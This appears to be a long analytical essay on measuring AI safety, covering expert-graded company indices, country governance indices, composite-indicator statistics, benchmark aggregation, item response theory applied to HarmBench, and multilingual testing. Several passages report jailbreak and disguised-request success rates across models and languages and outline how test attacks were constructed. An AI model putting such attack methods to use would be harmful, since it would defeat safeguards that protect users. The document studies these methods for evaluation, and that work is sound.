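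Even Current Harms only partly measures how models behave. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and the evidence file has no result for Meta's model on any of them. The panel therefore based Meta's D- on other evidence, such as the company's privacy practices, military work and child safety record. One reviewer cited a $375 million penalty that a New Mexico jury imposed on Meta for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The penalty is serious evidence about the company, but a school cannot use it to estimate how often Meta's chatbot gives a child a dangerous answer.

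An index can limit how much a high score in one domain offsets a low score in another by multiplying scores instead of adding them. If one company scores 3.6 and 0.4 in two domains and another scores 2.0 in both, both average 2.0. But the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 1.2 for the first company and 2.0 for the second. A zero in any domain makes the whole score zero, which may be right for a bridge missing one support but seems harsh for a company without a whistleblowing policy.

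### Would another panel give the same grades?

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which lets reviewers be frank about companies that fund or employ people in their field. But confidentiality also makes the scores' reliability hard to assess. A domain score of 2.0 could mean that four reviewers all gave a C, or that two gave an A and two gave an F. Outsiders cannot see this spread, so they cannot put a margin of error on any score.

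Suppose, for illustration, that four reviewers grade a company in one domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the domain score is then 0.6 / √4 = 0.3. Averaging six such domains reduces it to about 0.12 if the errors are independent, which is twelve times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Part of this error cancels when we compare two companies, because a strict reviewer marks both down.

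Scores from different editions of an index are hard to compare when the panel changes. DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), 1.02 that December and 0.47 in July 2026. Between the last two editions, two of the eight reviewers left, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. DeepSeek's practices may also have changed, and the December edition credited its employees with speaking more openly about risks. But readers can't tell how much of the difference in scores came from DeepSeek's practices and how much from changes in the panel, the indicators or the available evidence. The institute could help by publishing the six returning reviewers' scores separately, without naming the reviewers.

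The grades partly measure companies' willingness to talk to the Future of Life Institute. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey in 2026. Not answering can lower a grade by leaving gaps in the evidence, and it also counts directly, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. xAI had answered for the previous edition and Meta had not. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The survey can't be the whole reason, because Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

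### Companies under different laws

Comparing companies in different countries is even harder, because what a company needs to promise publicly depends on its country's laws. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often work under regulations, official standards and drafts of both. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules in each domain and lets them judge whether a Chinese draft standard should count for more or less than an American company's voluntary commitment.

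This is better than ignoring the difference, but it leaves unclear what the grade measures. For example, Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated content, so all three Chinese companies get credit for watermarking, while Google DeepMind built its watermark without such a requirement. The reason for the label doesn't matter to a user who wants to know whether a picture is artificial, but it does matter to a reviewer grading the company's sense of responsibility. The institute seems to lean towards the reviewer's view, since it describes the three Chinese companies' ratings as largely a reflection of their regulatory environment.

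Some indicators also fit one legal setting better than another. They include signing a European code of practice and reporting to a process set up by the G7, which does not include China. A company that does neither could still have products that refuse every request for help with fraud. Two companies with equally safe products may therefore get different grades because of where they are based, which would violate measurement invariance. Treating evidence equally cannot rule this out, and testing for it would require products whose safety had been measured in another way.

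Critics also question the panel's outlook. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. An endorsement is evidence of a company's policy position, but whether it is also evidence of safety depends on whether one accepts the panel's view of the risk.

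Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because customers can then add the controls they need. The evidence file partly supports this. Releasing weights counts against a company under fine-tuning, since anyone can train the safeguards away, but in its favour under privacy, since customers can run the model on their own machines.

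Open developers look better on a different set of indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on what they disclose, and the five developers that release weights have a higher average score than the eight that don't, overall and in every domain. But this gives Mistral only limited support, because it was among the companies that disclosed none of the basic facts about their models that the researchers looked for. Openness also does little to excuse Mistral's F in Current Harms, because its model did worst on most of the benchmarks in the file.

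### Grades for whole countries

National indices grade governments in the same way. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), introduced by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives each of 40 countries a score out of 100 based on six pillars: the governance environment, national safety institutions, laws and policy frameworks, research, international participation, and planning for existential risks. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7). Peru came last with 15.8.

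People in Lima and Chicago can use the same chatbot, with the same model and filters, so it isn't five times safer in Chicago. The index counts things such as safety institutes, research papers, patents and signatures on international declarations. These may help a government notice and respond to problems, which the index's subtitle calls "readiness".

One part of the index covers harm, using the number of AI incidents recorded for each country by a monitor at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor recorded 366 incidents in 2022 and 7,979 in 2024, but generative AI spread rapidly over the same period, so the rise doesn't show that systems became more dangerous per use. A country can also have many incidents because its systems are bad, because its people use AI a lot or because its newspapers report on it. Telling these causes apart would need a figure for how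 much people in each country use AI.

The pillar on existential risks gives 60% of its weight to government planning, but the index found nothing to score there in any country. The other 40% comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute's panel gave companies for their strategies in 2024. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China had a graded company, so the other 37 countries had no industry score either. The panel's opinion of Anthropic, for example, became part of the score for the United States. The two projects also share an expert, Zeng, who sat on the institute's panels in December 2025 and 2026. Agreement between the two projects would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

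*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 countries with 43 indicators in four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. China came first and the United States second. Zeng, Lu and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to the repeal of an executive order on AI safety, which lowered the country's score for legislation.

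The AGILE Index also gives a country points for developing AI, on the principle that the level of governance should match the level of development. New data centres and research labs therefore raise a country's total even if its rules stay the same. Public trust also raises the total, as part of governance effectiveness, so a government could lose points if it warned citizens about unreliable chatbots and their trust fell.

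The choice of pillars can change whether high-income or middle-income countries score higher on AI governance. Zeng and colleagues report that high-income countries average 48, 71, 58 and 43 on the four pillars, and middle-income countries average 24, 72, 38 and 46. With equal weights, high-income countries lead by 55 to 45. An index made only of the second and fourth pillars, governance environment and effectiveness, could also be called an index of AI governance, but it would put middle-income countries ahead by 59 to 57.

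### An older dispute about grading governments

Researchers debated these questions long before chatbots existed. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay developed in the 1990s, rate more than 200 countries and territories on six aspects of governance, including the rule of law and the control of corruption. They combine ratings by experts and commercial risk agencies with surveys of firms and households. The statistical model resembles the one for survey answers, but it estimates a country's governance instead of a person's attitude. It gives more weight to sources that agree closely with the others, on the assumption that their errors are smaller.

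Critics doubted that the six scores measured clearly defined concepts. Melissa Thomas argued in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (2010) that Kaufmann and Kraay had not shown that the indicators measured what they were named after. Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack found in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?* (2010) that the six were so closely related that they seemed to reflect one broad concept. The scores may be related because countries with honest officials also tend to have good courts, or because experts let their general impression of a country influence every rating.

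The same question arises for the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places in all six domains. These companies may be better in every domain, but reviewers who already think well of a company may also read ambiguous documents in its favour.

The other main objection concerned errors that experts share. Christiane Arndt and Charles Oman (2006), in *Uses and Abuses of Governance Indicators*, warned that rating agencies may consult the same reports or one another's ratings. If they do, their agreement is partly an echo, and a model that rewards agreement gives the echo extra weight. The margin of error also comes out too small. For n raters whose errors have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with one another, the standard error of the average is

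s × √( (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n )

With seven raters and s = 1, this is 0.38 if their errors are independent and 0.76 if the correlation is 0.5. Adding a thousand raters with the same correlation would barely help, since the figure can't fall below 0.71. The seven reviewers of AI companies all read the same file, compiled by one team, so any error in it is likely to mislead them all.

Kaufmann and Kraay, with Massimo Mastruzzi, answered their critics in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007) and later papers. They pointed out that they publish a margin of error for every score and warn readers that many differences between countries are too small to mean anything. Every measure of governance contains error, even apparently objective ones such as the number of laws, and most index publishers don't report how much. They also drew on about 30 organisations, so no single one could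 distort the scores much.

Kaufmann and Kraay replied that experts may agree because they are right, rather than because they share errors. If experts mainly copied one another, they should agree with each other much more than with surveys of firms and households, but Kaufmann and Kraay found little sign of this. They also replied that Thomas had offered no evidence that the indicators failed a test of validity.

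I think the replies defend the reliability of the scores much better than they defend what the scores measure. A margin of error describes how precisely the sources place a country on whatever they have in common, but not what that is. Thirty sources that share a general impression of a country will place it very precisely. Surveys of firms are a useful check on experts, but the people surveyed also read newspapers, so they may share the experts' impressions. Still, the critics offered no better measure for 200 countries, and the AI Safety Index would be more useful with margins like these.

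### Testing the choices behind a ranking

The builders of an index can at least test which of their choices affect the results. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends two exercises. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when the builders make other reasonable choices, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause the variation.

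The builders list the choices they could defend: which indicators to include, how to fill in missing data, how to normalise the indicators, how to weight them and whether to add or multiply them. A computer then picks a combination at random, calculates the whole index, records every rank and repeats this thousands of times. A country that comes fifth in the published table might rank between fourth and sixth in 90% of the runs, or between second and nineteenth. The handbook also suggests summarising the results as the average number of places countries move from their published rank.

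To find the cause, the analyst calculates for each choice

S = V( E[Y | X] ) / V(Y)

Here Y is a company's rank, X is one of the choices, E[Y | X] is the average rank for each option of that choice, and V is the variance. Consider an invented example with two sets of weights and two ways of combining scores. With equal weights, a company ranks fifth whether the analyst adds or multiplies the scores. With the other weights, it ranks seventh by adding and ninth by multiplying. The four ranks have a variance of 2.75. The average rank is 5 under the equal weights and 8 under the others, which gives a variance of 2.25, so S for the weights is 2.25 / 2.75 = 0.82. For the method of combining, the averages are 6 and 7, so S is 0.09. The remaining 0.09 comes from the two choices acting together. Most of the variation in this company's rank comes from the weights, so they matter most in a dispute over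 its rank.

Outsiders can do some of this testing for the AI Safety Index. Anthropic leads OpenAI in every domain except Risk Assessment, where both have a C+. OpenAI would come first only if Risk Assessment had more than half of the total weight, so Anthropic's first place hardly depends on the equal weighting. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud does depend on it, as the arithmetic above shows. Only the institute has the individual grades, so only it can test how the results change when one reviewer drops out or when all reviewers have to weight the indicators in the same way.

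The method tests only the choices the analyst thinks of varying. The United States could rank near the top and Peru near the bottom in ten thousand runs of the Global Index for AI Safety with different weights, but the index would still be ranking countries on preparedness.

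## Does an overall benchmark score measure one property?

Automated tests record a model's answers instead of relying on a panel's opinions. This avoids some problems with expert grades, such as reviewers letting their general impression of a company influence its grade in every domain. But most test suites still report a single number, and a reader who sees that a model scored 0.9 for safety will naturally assume that the number measures one property. Researchers can test this assumption by examining the individual answers behind the score.

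### How two well-known suites reach one result

HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard, averages scores from five benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) chose them to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions about social groups | Choosing the correct answer, not the stereotype |
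| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 short, plainly harmful requests | Harmless answers |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests of many kinds | Harmless answers |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Messages that testers wrote to provoke harmful answers | Harmless answers |
| XSTest | Harmful requests, mixed with innocent ones that sound harmful | Refusing the former and helping with the latter |

BBQ's score is the share of correct answers. For the other four benchmarks, two language models grade each answer, and the suite averages their grades. Each benchmark has a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the five. A model that refuses everything would score well on three of them and badly on part of XSTest, so the mean mixes caution with helpfulness.

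AILuminate, a benchmark from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, converts a system's failure rate into a grade. MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1, and by October 2026 the benchmark had reached version 1.4, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline. The public grading scale is from version 1.0. In that version, testers send a system 12,000 unpublished prompts in twelve hazard categories, and a group of judge models classifies each answer as meeting or violating a written standard. The grade depends on how the system's violation rate compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons constructs from the two best-scoring small open-weight models.

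| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts and a chatbot does so for 2.8%. The chatbot's rate is 1.4 times the reference rate, so it gets a Good. If better small models come out and the reference rate drops to 1%, the chatbot's rate is 2.8 times the reference rate and it gets a Fair, even though its answers haven't changed. A relative grade like this suits a buyer comparing products, but not a regulator who wants to know whether a product has become safer.

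The grades are also coarse. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists version 1.0 results for 15 systems from 2024. Eight received a grade of Good, which covers a threefold range of violation rates.

Like any average, the overall grade can hide a serious fault. A chatbot that gave unsafe answers to 24% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm and to none of the others would have an overall rate of 2%, if all twelve categories had equal numbers of prompts. Against a reference rate of 2%, that would earn a Good. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and this chatbot would presumably get a Poor for suicide and self-harm, so a buyer can find the problem by checking the hazard grades.

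### Ordinary requests and attacks

Refusing a plainly worded request and resisting an attack are different properties, and models can rank differently on them. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on HarmBench, first with ordinary prompts and then with text added to get around the models' safeguards. Scores fell by 26% on average. Under attack, GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth and Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third.

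MLCommons therefore measures resistance to attack separately. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight systems the same requests in plain and disguised form, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Hardly any of the systems changed by close to the average of 7.6 percentage points. The three smaller ones got worse by about 21 points, so the five larger ones hardly changed on average, and three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues warn that the lower rates may not reflect real robustness, since a system might fail to understand a disguised request, or refuse anything that looks like an attack, even a harmless question.

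### Tests that nearly every model passes

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether a single property underlies HELM Safety's scores for harmful requests. The proposed property is harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or prohibited requests. It is a good candidate because developers deliberately train models to decline such requests, so the tendency could plausibly be a single disposition that models have to different degrees.

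Four of HELM Safety's benchmarks seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests, if we count only the harmful part of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues found, using results from 81 models, that three of the four were saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the models. On AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, the average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, still showed much variation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) also raises the problem of saturation, because regulators rely on benchmarks.

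A saturated test still counts toward the average but has little effect on the ranking. If two models tie on the other four benchmarks and differ by 0.10 on HarmBench, their overall scores differ by 0.02. Readers may conclude that the models are about equally safe, although one fails 40 more of HarmBench's 400 requests.

Models can saturate a safety benchmark without being safe. SimpleSafetyTests contains only 100 blunt requests, and Kaiyom and colleagues regard passing it as a low bar. They also say that HELM Safety covers too few risks to certify a model as safe. A saturated test can still identify a weak model. Nobody is likely to replace the saturated parts of HELM Safety soon. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026 and that its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. The newest models in the audit date from November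 2025.

### Two models with the same score

HarmBench has three types of item. Standard items are direct harmful requests, contextual items put the request inside a longer scenario, and copyright items ask the model to reproduce protected text. Two models could have the same total score but score differently on the three types.

| Type of item | Number of items | Passed by model A | Passed by model B |
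|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 199 | 194 | 160 |
| Contextual | 99 | 96 | 82 |
| Copyright | 100 | 50 | 98 |
| All | 398 | 340 | 340 |

Models A and B both pass 85% of the items. Model A reproduces protected text half the time but declines nearly all other harmful requests. Model B doesn't reproduce protected text but complies with about one in five of the other harmful requests. A school would want model A and a publisher worried about lawsuits might want model B, but neither can use the overall score to choose, because it is the same for both models.

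Real models may not differ in this way, though. If models that refuse more standard requests also refuse more copyright requests, the total score hides little about them. A lower pass rate on copyright requests wouldn't be enough to show such a difference, because those requests could be harder for all models.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, separates the difficulty of an item from the ability of whoever takes the test. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

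P(pass) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

This is the formula that Zhang and colleagues used for ten languages, without the language terms. Here θ is the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, b is the item's difficulty, and a, called the discrimination, is again how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

A model whose ability (θ) equals the item's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of passing. On an item with b = 0 and a = 1, a strong model with θ = 1 passes 73% of the time and a weak one with θ = −1 passes 27% of the time. If a is 3 instead, the figures are 95% and 5%, so results on the item are much stronger evidence of which model is better.

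The researchers estimate these values from a table showing which model passed which item, using a program that finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table. With one ability per model, the formula can explain why every model does worse on copyright, since those items may just be difficult. But it fits models like A and B poorly. If A has the higher θ, it should have the better chance on copyright items too, but A fails half of them and B fails almost none.

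The formula can be extended by giving each model several abilities:

P(pass) = σ( a₁ × (θ₁ − b₁) + a₂ × (θ₂ − b₂) + … )

Stewart and colleagues' main version has three abilities, or factors, one for each type of item. A model's result on a copyright item depends only on its copyright ability, so model A can have a low value for that ability and high values for the other two.

### One dimension or three?

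A statistical model that assumes more abilities will nearly always fit a table of results better, even if the extra abilities only capture chance variation. Stewart and colleagues therefore hid a random 20% of the roughly 32,000 results, fitted each version of the model to the rest, and tested how well it predicted the hidden results. They did this five times with different random splits. They counted an answer as a pass only if both judge models gave it full marks, and lost two of HarmBench's 400 items in the process.

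They scored the predictions by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averaged over all predictions. If a prediction gives the model a 90% chance of passing, the loss is 0.11 if the model passes and 2.30 if it fails. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would give 0.69.

| Version | Average log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 0.470 |
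| One ability, best version | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, not tied to types of item | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three abilities, by type of item | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, by subject of the request | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional version has a third parameter for each item, the minimum chance of passing that even the weakest model has. Its log-loss is 0.322, which means that it typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%. With three factors, the log-loss is 0.258, or about 77%. The gain is modest, but it appeared in all five splits and with every set of starting values tried. One ability is therefore not enough to account for these results, and the HarmBench average can't be read as a measure of a single property called harmful refusal.

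The log-loss of 0.470 in the first row makes the one-ability model look worse than it is. A simpler version, in which all items discriminate equally, reached 0.330 and also fitted the training data better. The two-parameter formula includes that version as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. Because it didn't, the program probably failed to find the best values. The conclusion doesn't depend on this row, because when Stewart and colleagues made all items discriminate equally, moving from one ability to three still lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

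The number of abilities is unsettled, since versions with three and seven abilities predict about equally well. Stewart and colleagues prefer the version with three because it has fewer values to estimate.

Much of the separation seems to come from copyright. The standard and contextual abilities correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates at 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a song depends largely on whether it memorised the words in training, and a model that never memorised them will pass without refusing anything.

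To check whether the copyright items fully explained the result, they removed those items and compared one ability with two. Two abilities still predicted better in every split, but the difference was small (0.278 against 0.293). They took this as a sign of some remaining structure, but not as proof that refusing a direct request and refusing one inside a scenario are different properties.

### Matching OpenAI and Anthropic models

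If HarmBench measured only how well models refuse harmful requests, two models equally good at refusing them should have the same chance of passing each item, regardless of who built them. An item shows differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing it. Such an item breaks measurement invariance, as the vaguer Thai fraud prompt did. A difference in the groups' average scores is not enough to show differential item functioning, because one group may really be better at refusing.

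Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models because only these two developers had enough models on the leaderboard. They estimated each model's overall refusal ability, sorted the models into three bands by ability and compared the developers within each band, one item at a time. For example, if 6 of 8 OpenAI models and 2 of 4 Anthropic models in the middle band pass an item, the odds of passing are 6 to 2 for OpenAI and 2 to 2 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the results from the three bands into one odds ratio for each item, which should be close to 1 if the developer makes no difference.

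With 398 items, a few odds ratios will be far from 1 by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer had no effect and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged an item in the real results only if it was more extreme than 95% of those extremes. They checked the findings with a second method that used each model's exact ability instead of ability bands.

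| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal ability | 13 | 17 |
| Ability on the same type of item | 1 | 2 |
| Ability on the same subject | 2 | 5 |

The invented models A and B show how matching on overall ability can produce flags. They have the same total score, so they are matched, but they will differ on many copyright items and on many standard ones. If one developer's models tend to resemble A and the other's resemble B, the developer will seem to affect results on all these items. When we match models on copyright ability alone, A and B are no longer matched, and the apparent effect goes away.

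But the narrower match could also hide a real difference. If one developer trained its models specifically to refuse copyright requests, that training would raise their estimated copyright ability, and the comparison would then count the developer's effect as ability. Stewart and colleagues therefore say that the fading flags are consistent with an effect of averaging but do not prove it.

Matching by type removed much of the difference between the developers, but probably not all of it. The strict threshold also makes the change look more complete than it is. Under a looser threshold, which should flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 94 items with the broad match and 50 with the match by type.

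Closed models passed 78% of the items on average and open-weight models passed 51%, but a comparison of the two groups flagged no items under the strict threshold. So there is no strong sign that particular items work differently for the two groups, and the gap may reflect a real difference in how often the models comply with harmful requests.

All these results come from a small set of related models. The OpenAI group includes three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of GPT-5, and the Anthropic group includes some models twice, with extended reasoning on and off. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so 11 of them provide less information than 11 unrelated ones would. Stewart and colleagues note that this may have inflated the number of flags. The similarity between models also limits the comparison of log-losses, because the researchers hid individual results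 rather than whole models. The program could often use a closely related model's results to help predict a hidden one, so we don't know how well three factors would predict the results of a model from a new developer.

Another weakness is the use of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges. If GPT-4o scores the style of other OpenAI models higher, the developer would appear to matter for a reason unrelated to refusal. Google, a competitor of both developers, supported the audit, but the HELM data and the audit's code are public, so others can repeat it.

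### What the scores refer to

Even a score that measured a single property would need some connection to harm outside the test. In a review first released in January 2026, Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of 210 safety benchmarks explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without such a basis, a fall in a model's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 may or may not mean that users encounter half as much harm.

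However, using a standard wouldn't make a score measure a single property. HELM Safety takes its lists of harms from AI companies' rules for users, and AILuminate has its own written standard. Such lists group together things that people want to prohibit, and there is no reason to expect a model that handles one badly to handle the others badly. Resistance to a persistent user could be another property, and the 68% of benchmarks that rely on single-turn exchanges don't measure it.

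Most benchmarks also don't measure how severe a failure is. Yu and colleagues report that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the levels.

Harm from copyright infringement can be estimated in dollars because courts award damages for it. Yu and colleagues estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items by the share of queries that resemble an attack (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and typical damages of about $31,600. Each factor is a rough guess. No similar calculation exists for instructions that help someone make a chemical weapon, yet the HarmBench average counts giving those instructions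 the same as reproducing a song.

### When an overall score is good enough

Stewart and colleagues accept that an overall score can rank models on safety in general, and that this is enough for some purposes. A school average doesn't measure one ability either, but it can still help a university decide whom to interview. A company choosing among 80 models could likewise use an overall score to drop the worst 60, then look at the separate results for the rest. Before dropping them, it should check that none of the 60 did badly only on harms that don't matter to it.

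An overall score ranks models more reliably when the abilities it combines are strongly correlated. If abilities follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.785 between standard and contextual ability means that the model with the higher standard ability also has the higher contextual ability in about 79% of pairs. For standard and copyright ability, with a correlation of 0.451, this falls to 65%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. An average of standard and contextual items will therefore usually rank two models correctly on both abilities, but adding copyright items makes those rankings less accurate.

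Overall scores are also more precise, because they use more items. The smallest subject category in HarmBench has 22 items, so an 80% pass rate on it has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the same pass rate on all 398 items. Someone who compares models separately on every subject will find many differences that are only noise.

For HarmBench, a reasonable compromise is to report the copyright items separately and average the other 298. This raises the margin of error only from about 3.9 to 4.5 points, and the average comes much closer to measuring refusal.

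## How do results differ between languages and countries?

HarmBench's requests are in English, so a school in Seoul can learn little from its scores about how a model answers in Korean. Most safety research has the same limit. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, more than 90% of which cover only English. Researchers who test other languages often find that models behave somewhat less safely in them, though not for every kind of request. Part of the difference can come from the test itself.

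### Two models in ten languages

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Canada, Kenya and several other countries ran the multilingual exercise mentioned earlier, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and published its results in January 2026. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They translated 699 prompts into nine languages, some only in part, producing over 6,000 new ones. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. Where the LLM judge and the human annotator disagreed, the human label counted.

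On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The testers didn't reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it.

The models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. The Japanese team reported that attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The Korean team found 98 cases in which an attack succeeded only in Korean and 29 in which it succeeded only in English.

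The pattern was reversed for privacy, which surprised the testers. English acceptability was about 8% lower than that of the best other language for one model and about 14% lower for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap, because the top score was probably partly due to chance. The overall results for French and English were only about one percentage point apart, but they hid differences in both directions. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts, and 8 to 10 points better in English on the jailbreaks.

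These figures come from one run per language and, in most languages, very few annotators. Testing took place up to February 2025, on models that were already fairly old when the results came out. The pattern for jailbreaks is large enough to take seriously, but a gap of two or three points between languages is too small.

The kind of request also mattered in *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which gave models pairs of images and text in ten languages. Attacks succeeded more often in languages with less training data when the harmful content was mainly in the text, and more often in the major languages when it was mainly in the image. With harmless requests, results may hardly differ between languages. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused most often, yet it declined only about 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%),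 but 14 of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu.

### Five possible causes of a difference

If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in an English test and 20% in a Thai one, at least five things could cause the difference.

| Cause | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer did less safety training in Thai | Compare it with other models on the same prompts |
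| The translation | The Thai prompts lost a word that made the harmful purpose obvious | Have native speakers compare the two versions |
| The difficulty of the items | Someone wrote the Thai prompts separately and disguised them better | See whether nearly all models do worse on them |
| The judge | It mistakes harmless Thai answers for unsafe ones | Have native speakers label a sample |
| Local norms | The answer describes something legal in one country and illegal in the other | Ask people who know the local law and customs |

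Only the first cause means that the chatbot's safeguards are weaker in Thai. If local norms differ, the chatbot may behave the same way in both languages and still do more harm in one country. The other three causes are measurement faults that break measurement invariance, as using a milder word for "trust" does in a survey.

Several causes can affect results at once and cancel each other out. For example, if a chatbot gives twice as many unsafe answers in Thai as in English, but the judge misses half of the unsafe answers in Thai and none in English, the chatbot will appear equally safe in both languages.

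### Translated prompts

Researchers can translate one set of prompts into every language to try to compare models fairly on the same requests, but many items have to be discarded or repaired. Shi and colleagues started with 145,440 candidate pairs of images and text and threw out 45,000. They corrected another 18,563 by hand, which is 18% of those they kept. Not all the faults were in the translation, since some images were unreadable or didn't match the text.

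Translating only part of a prompt can also complicate testing. In the joint test, some Farsi prompts contained English names, so they mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment that varied which part of a prompt was in English and which in Spanish or Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the time in all nine combinations, but a Mistral model's refusal rate depended much more on which part was translated. Testers who record only that a prompt "contains Spanish" therefore omit which part is in Spanish, a detail that can change the result.

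Even a perfect translation can produce an invalid test if testers mark the answers by the wrong country's laws. One of the joint test's prompts about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The poem's Canadian copyright expired on 1 January 2016, following the 50th anniversary of Eliot's death, so a chatbot can help a user in Toronto copy it without helping anyone break copyright law, and refusing would only be unhelpful. Under the original marking scheme, testers would have recorded the helpful answer as a failure.

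Neither model listed Cantonese as a supported language, and both rarely answered entirely in it. One answered fully in English half the time and fully in Mandarin 42% of the time. The results show what a Cantonese speaker would get from these models, but they provide little evidence of how safe the models would be if they answered in Cantonese.

### Locally written prompts

The alternative is to write prompts for each country from scratch. Choi and colleagues did this for XL-SafetyBench, published in May 2026. It contains 5,500 test cases for ten countries, with one language per country: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They tested 37 models, 10 of them widely used around the world and 27 built for a particular country or its language.

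For each country, the researchers chose 50 kinds of harm. Half were the same for every country, such as online drug trafficking, and half were specific to that country. The South Korean ones include fraud involving *jeonse*, where tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. Language models drafted harmful requests of each kind, and two native speakers picked the best three for each. Another model then disguised each request in three ways, each of which had succeeded against a different older model. This produced 450 attacks per country (50 × 3 × 3).

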